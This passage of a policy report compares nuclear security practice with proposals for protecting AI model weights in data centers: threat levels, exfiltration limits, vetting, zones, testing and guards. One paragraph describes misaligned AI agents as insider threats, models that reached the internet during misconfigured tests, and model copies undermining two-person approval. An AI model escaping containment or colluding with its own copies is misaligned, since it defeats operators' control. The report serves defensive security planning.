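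An operator could do without forecasts for a network that sends out very little. If the total sent since the weights were created is smaller than the smallest useful copy, no useful copy can have left through that connection. Suppose that copy is 125 gigabytes, one sixteenth of the assumed file. This guarantee would last 125 days for a research enclave that sends out one gigabyte a day, but only three hours for a public service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day.

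The guarantee holds only if the count of outgoing data is accurate. Greenblatt proposes splitting the signal in the outbound cable among several independent counters, some built from different hardware and none connected to the internet. Staff would read the counters' displays in person. Someone other than the server administrators should do this, because insiders who keep the records can hide their own thefts, and Smirnov kept the records of the uranium he was stealing.

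## Which nuclear methods carry over to AI data centers, and which do not?

Besides path analysis, nuclear protection includes a threat description from the government, vetted staff, separate networks for security equipment, regular exercises and armed guards. Designers of secure data centers have adopted some of these practices but not others.

### Three proposals from 2026

The most detailed plan is the SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues drafted in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force. This non-profit group works with security staff from AI developers, data center companies and government. It wants developers to be able to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to do so. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff programs. It adds these measures to a general catalogue of security controls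 from NIST, the US standards institute.

Everything with network access to the protected information must be inside a "Red Zone", a space that meets some of the US rules for handling secret intelligence. A Red Zone has unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, motion detectors, and shielding against stray radio signals. It has no windows unless safety codes require them, and staff may not bring in wireless devices. People enter and leave through mantraps. The weights stay in the Weight Enclaves, which run only software that the developer has tested and signed.

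RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a narrower kind of site, which would run finished models but not train them. The design divides the computers into strictly separate parts, connects them with one-way data links, and uses mathematical proofs to check that critical components behave as specified. RAND thinks such a site could be built with existing technology. But its software would be fixed and its connections limited, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

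*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compares widely used security standards with the needs of a data center that one company owns and uses to train models. The foundation found that none of these standards was designed for AI training, although many of their controls apply. It recommended adapting an existing catalogue such as NIST's, as the SL5 draft does.

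The SL5 standard includes no timed path analysis and no test of a blended attack. The published summaries of RAND's design and the foundation's gap analysis mention neither.

NIST is also working on guidance. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for public comment, covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related project. Someone has to check the two parts together, because a blended attack would involve both. The agenda of a 2026 workshop at NIST lists talks on the SL5 standard and on a RAND standard for Security Level 3 (NIST, 2026).

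| Nuclear method | Closest equivalent in AI proposals | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Design basis threat | RAND's categories of attacker | A government decision about which attackers a site must defeat |
| Path analysis | Deadlines for responding to alarms, limits on outbound data | Delay times for doors, walls and server racks |
| Insider program | Five levels of vetting, two-person rule | Government background checks |
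| Security zones | Weight Enclaves, one-way links | A good way to divide a training cluster |
| Force-on-force exercises | Proposed government "live-fire" tests | A pass mark and a measured response time |
| Armed response | Alarm responders, automatic erasure | A force able to defeat a stated number of attackers |

### Which attackers must a site defeat?

RAND introduced five security levels (SL1 to SL5) in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level is a set of protections matched to a more capable category of attacker than the one before. In a later proposal for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, some of the people behind that report explain that SL2 protects against professional but opportunistic attackers, and that a developer would need at least SL3 to protect against cybercrime syndicates or insiders. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the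 RAND report, describes SL4 and SL5 as protection against highly sophisticated attackers, including states.

For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues assume an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. These attackers can work for years, spend up to $1 billion, and use access that a state has built up over decades.

Nuclear operators must protect against a design basis threat, but AI developers choose which of RAND's security levels to aim for. RAND's levels only describe what each degree of protection would take. When IFP published its proposal, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, found that developers' security frameworks differed in their methods for assessing models, their criteria for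 requiring more protection, and their planned controls.

The public US design basis threat lists weapons, vehicles and insiders but doesn't describe the cyber attack. The SL5 description covers the attackers' skill, time and money, but not how many of them would come to the building or what tools they would carry. A billion-dollar operation could send an armed team or bribe one technician, and the team and the technician would take very different amounts of time to get through a door. A path analyst at a data center would therefore need a threat description that combines both kinds of information.

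SL5 also demands more of a company than nuclear rules do in one respect. States expect to help nuclear operators against attackers beyond the design basis threat, whereas an SL5 developer has to plan for attacks by the most capable states from the start. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private companies may not be able to do this without government help.

### Deadlines for guards but not for doors

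The SL5 standard limits the time allowed to respond to an alarm, which is one of the inputs to path analysis. Following the rules for secret intelligence, it allows five minutes if the protected material is in the open and 15 if it is in approved locked containers. The five-minute limit presumably applies to running servers, since they cannot run inside a locked safe.

However, the standard doesn't specify how long the doors, walls and racks must delay an intruder after the alarm. Suppose an intruder sets off an alarm at the Red Zone door and needs seven more minutes to take a drive and leave. By EASI's formula, with standard deviations of 30 percent, responders who take five minutes have a 0.78 chance of arriving in time. If they take 15 minutes, the chance is 0.05. For a 0.9 chance, the site would need about nine minutes of delay for a five-minute response and about 27 for a 15-minute response.

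Adding a delay requirement would be fairly easy. Developers could test doors and racks as nuclear sites do, and draw an adversary sequence diagram before construction, while moving a wall is still cheap. This is probably the nuclear method that needs the least adapting, at least for break-ins, but it is much less useful against a hacker whose intrusion sets off no alarm.

Shared buildings shorten an adversary's physical path. More than 90 percent of public data centers rent space to several companies, according to *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026). These buildings hold about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. A spy can rent a rack near the target's instead of breaking in, and landlords rarely advertise who their other tenants are.

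If an adversary could rent a room between the portal and the vault at the three-layer site, only the vault's sensor and door would remain. With a 15-minute response, the probability of interruption would fall from 0.66 to less than 0.01. Guards in the building who could respond in two minutes would raise it to 0.48. A nuclear operator would avoid the problem by never renting out the room. A January 2025 US rule would have required companies to keep model weights on separate servers from other companies' data, but Shah and Feldman describe it as effectively dead.

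### Vetting staff, contractors and AI agents

Insider programs carry over well, because engineers can misuse access to model weights much as technicians can misuse access to uranium. The SL5 standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and people at the top two levels are also interviewed. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at higher levels must report foreign contacts and travel, and those at the highest level accept restrictions on what they do after they leave.

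Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be there at all times. Any operation on the weights that needs two approvals must also include someone from that level.

The main weakness is that companies can use only the records that private employers may lawfully see. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that these records are enough against a state that plants or recruits employees. They also say that privacy laws in California and Illinois may hinder staff monitoring. IFP suggests that AI companies may need exceptions to employment law, and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent.

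Data centers also have more visitors to watch than nuclear sites do. Shah and Feldman write that short-term local contractors constantly swap servers, which gives them chances to install altered parts. Suppose a site has 100,000 AI chips and 5 percent of them need hands-on repair each year, which makes 5,000 repairs, or about 14 a day. If each repair takes an hour and two vetted employees watch the contractor, escorting takes 10,000 staff hours a year, or about six full-time jobs, which the operator of a site that size can afford.

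Recognizing an altered part is harder because it may look identical to a genuine one. The SL5 standard calls for physically inspecting critical hardware with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. If inspectors wrongly suspected 1 percent of the 5,000 replacement parts, they would have 50 false alarms a year, while an attacker might need to get only one altered part through.

AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, could also become insiders. An agent working inside a data center already has access, may have authority to change systems, and may be skilled at hacking. Thiergart and colleagues therefore treat misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, as a distinct insider threat, but their draft has no measures specific to misaligned models. Anthropic's 2026 report on models that reached the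 internet during misconfigured tests shows that operators can be wrong about where an agent can go. Analysts could include an agent in their scenarios as another insider, as Snell and Rivers do with a hacker. Background checks don't work on agents, so operators have to test them, limit their access and monitor what they do. A two-person rule also gives little protection if copies of the same model fill both roles, because an error that leads one to approve a harmful action may well affect the other.

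### Zones around weights that are in use

The IAEA advises dividing digital systems into zones, and the AI proposals contain close equivalents. A Weight Enclave is a zone with the strictest protection, and the SL5 standard keeps most research outside it.

The network inside the enclave is much harder to divide. At the three-layer site, each sensor could have its own network because the sensors worked independently, but training a large model requires many chips to exchange data continuously. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that this internal traffic makes splitting the network or inspecting its traffic less useful. A hacker who gets into the cluster may therefore face few further barriers, which makes detection at the enclave's boundary more important.

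The foundation recommends giving the highest level of protection to the management network, which administrators use to control machines and update their built-in software. A hacker who takes over this network could affect the whole cluster, much as one who controls a nuclear site's alarm display can make separate sensor networks useless.

Nuclear operators can keep material in a locked vault until someone needs it. AI developers cannot do the same with a model's weights, because they earn money from the model only while the weights are in a computer's memory. Encryption protects stored weights, but the chips need them in readable form. Thiergart and colleagues want the chips to decrypt the weights internally and block access even from the host computer. Current chips fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the host's main processor for part of this protection,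 and manufacturers' commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

Developers also save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, so they can resume after a failure. The foundation considers existing standards inadequate for protecting checkpoints. If ten stores each held one kilogram of uranium, a thief who wanted ten kilograms would have to rob all of them, but a thief who wants a model needs only one copy and can choose the least protected. An analyst would therefore have to search the paths to every copy and take the lowest score.

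RAND's one-way links solve part of the problem. A data center that runs an AI model for users needs one link to receive questions and another to send answers. If hardware makes the outgoing link one-way, nobody can use it to send commands in. But a thief inside could still send the model's weights out with the answers, so the outgoing link also needs a limit on its data rate or a check on its contents.

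Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to remove plutonium from a nuclear site, whereas a public AI service may send answers to millions of customers. Thiergart and colleagues note that an adversary can use a model's outputs to distill it, which means training another model to imitate it. A customer who does this passes no barrier and never touches the weights, so an analyst has no physical path to draw. The SL5 standard largely avoids the problem by prohibiting outside connections, but a developer that sells access to its best models cannot do that.

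### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Path analysis is also of little use for protecting ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) studies the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. From 2012 to 2023, these halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival two years behind would need eight times as much computing power, and stealing the right ideas could remove that disadvantage.

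Someone can pass on an idea over dinner in a few minutes without setting off an alarm, so in EASI's terms the path has almost no delay and no detection. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that model weights are easier to defend in this respect because nobody can memorize terabytes of numbers.

The nuclear industry has the same difficulty protecting its secrets. A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs out of the Netherlands, and locking up the uranium would not have stopped him.

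Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the part of the secret they need. Suppose 200 employees know an important technique and each has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it in a given year. If the chances are independent, the technique has about a 63 percent chance of leaking that year. With 20 employees, the chance is about 10 percent. But researchers who can't discuss their work with colleagues may make fewer discoveries. At the two highest levels of protection, companies might also have to restrict researchers' travel and communication. A company could reasonably choose strong protection for its weights and accept a lower level for its ideas.

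### Testing with real attackers

The closest AI equivalent to force-on-force exercises is IFP's proposal for quarterly "live-fire" exercises on strategically important AI systems. US intelligence and military cyber agencies would attack the systems using unknown software flaws, physical intrusion and deception. They would also test what someone with an employee's credentials could do. Developers would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

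This comes close to testing a blended attack, although the proposal doesn't require testers to combine the techniques in one operation. The proposal also sets no pass mark. Testers could supply figures for path analysis by trying to remove a harmless file the size of the weights, by network or on a drive, while observers record when staff first notice the attempt and how long they take to stop it. Repeating the test with cameras or network monitors out of service would show how much the site depends on them.

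A few exercises a year would still leave a lot of uncertainty. If a site passed all 12 exercises in three years, a 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 74 to 100 percent. The site might also have replaced much of its hardware in that time, so the early results could describe a system that no longer exists. Operators could get more data by testing individual parts often, for example by timing how long staff take to cut a connection. They could save full exercises for testing how the parts work together.

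The SL5 standard builds on a NIST control that calls for tests of whether data can get out but lets each organization choose how often to run them. Paper checks alone are a weak substitute for these tests. Mitch and colleagues describe card payment companies that received security certificates despite serious weaknesses, because the scanning tools used to check them missed known flaws.

### Does a data center need armed guards?

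None of the three proposals is known to include an armed force like a nuclear site's. The SL5 standard sets deadlines for responding to alarms but does not specify the number of responders, weapons or attackers. Two unarmed guards could meet the five-minute deadline and still lose to six armed intruders, so the standard leaves the probability of neutralization undefined.

There are good reasons to give armed guards a lower priority at a data center than at a nuclear site. Staff can stop a network theft by cutting the connection, and a state that wants to copy model weights has more to gain from doing so secretly than from an armed raid.

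A data center could also stop a theft by erasing the data, which a nuclear site cannot do with uranium. The SL5 standard suggests that chips could erase sensitive data when they detect tampering. If an intruder has two minutes of work left when a sensor reacts, guards who take five minutes on average would have a 0.03 chance of arriving in time, but a chip that erases its data within seconds would almost certainly be fast enough.

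Erasure protects only against theft. A saboteur might trigger it deliberately to shut the site down, and a false alarm would also shut it down. Keeping backups elsewhere makes recovery easier but gives thieves another copy to steal. If the government wants a data center to keep running during an attack, the site may need strong protection for its power and cooling, and guards who can defeat an armed team. Thiergart and colleagues therefore make some building requirements depend on whether sabotage is part of the threat.

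### Is nuclear-style protection worth its cost and secrecy?

The argument for government rules is much the same as for nuclear plants. If someone steals a dangerous model, the public may suffer far more than the company, so the company has too little reason to pay for protection. IFP adds that a developer that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found that existing data centers and AI developers are not secure enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing model weights.

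Mitch and colleagues compared US security rules in several industries, including nuclear power. They conclude that mandatory government standards would probably provide the most security for AI but also impose the highest costs. Strict rules could keep small companies out of the market, slow down large ones, and help competitors in countries without similar rules. It is also less certain that these costs are justified for AI than for reactors, because there is little precedent showing how a security failure at an AI company could cause great harm to society.

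Guards are probably a small part of the cost. Keeping ten guard posts staffed around the clock takes about 50 people. At an assumed $150,000 each, they would cost $7.5 million a year, less than 0.1 percent of the price of a $10 billion data center. Secure buildings cost much more, and IFP expects a program to build full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars.

The work lost to isolation may burden developers even more. Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside a Weight Enclave, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that training one model across several sites might become impossible. It therefore makes sense to judge each measure separately. Escorts, mantraps and timed tests of doors are cheap enough for any site with valuable weights, while full isolation is easier to justify for models whose theft could cause a catastrophe.

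Waiting until such a model exists would delay protection, because chip designers need years to add security features. IAPS notes that building protection in from the start is also simpler and cheaper than adding it later. IFP and the SL5 Task Force therefore want developers to prepare for SL5 now, without having to adopt it yet.

Rules can also become outdated or lapse. Mitch and colleagues report that the US government went more than a decade without updating its cyber security guidance for chemical plants, and that its legal authority for the chemical program expired in 2023. AI hardware changes much faster than chemical plants, so a detailed list of controls would quickly become outdated. A performance requirement, such as a minimum probability of stopping a theft, would last longer but need a regulator with enough skilled inspectors. Mitch and colleagues also could not establish which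 existing regimes produce the best security, because too little performance data is public. The long history of nuclear regulation is therefore a weaker reason to copy it than it may seem.

Secrecy is another difficulty. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies might need classified contracts to get adequate vetting, but they have not settled how to screen foreign staff, whom many AI developers employ. IFP notes that the US government has kept some of its anti-tampering technology from companies because it is sensitive. Without government help, a private company may be unable to reach the highest level of security, but accepting that help could restrict whom it hires and what it can publish.

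A secret threat description would also make it harder for outsiders to judge a developer's claims, as it does with nuclear plants. Under the SL5 draft, the company's own security chief or site security manager certifies the building. Thiergart and colleagues question how much assurance this gives compared with government approval. Independent inspectors could assess the site against a secret number of attackers and publish only whether it passed.
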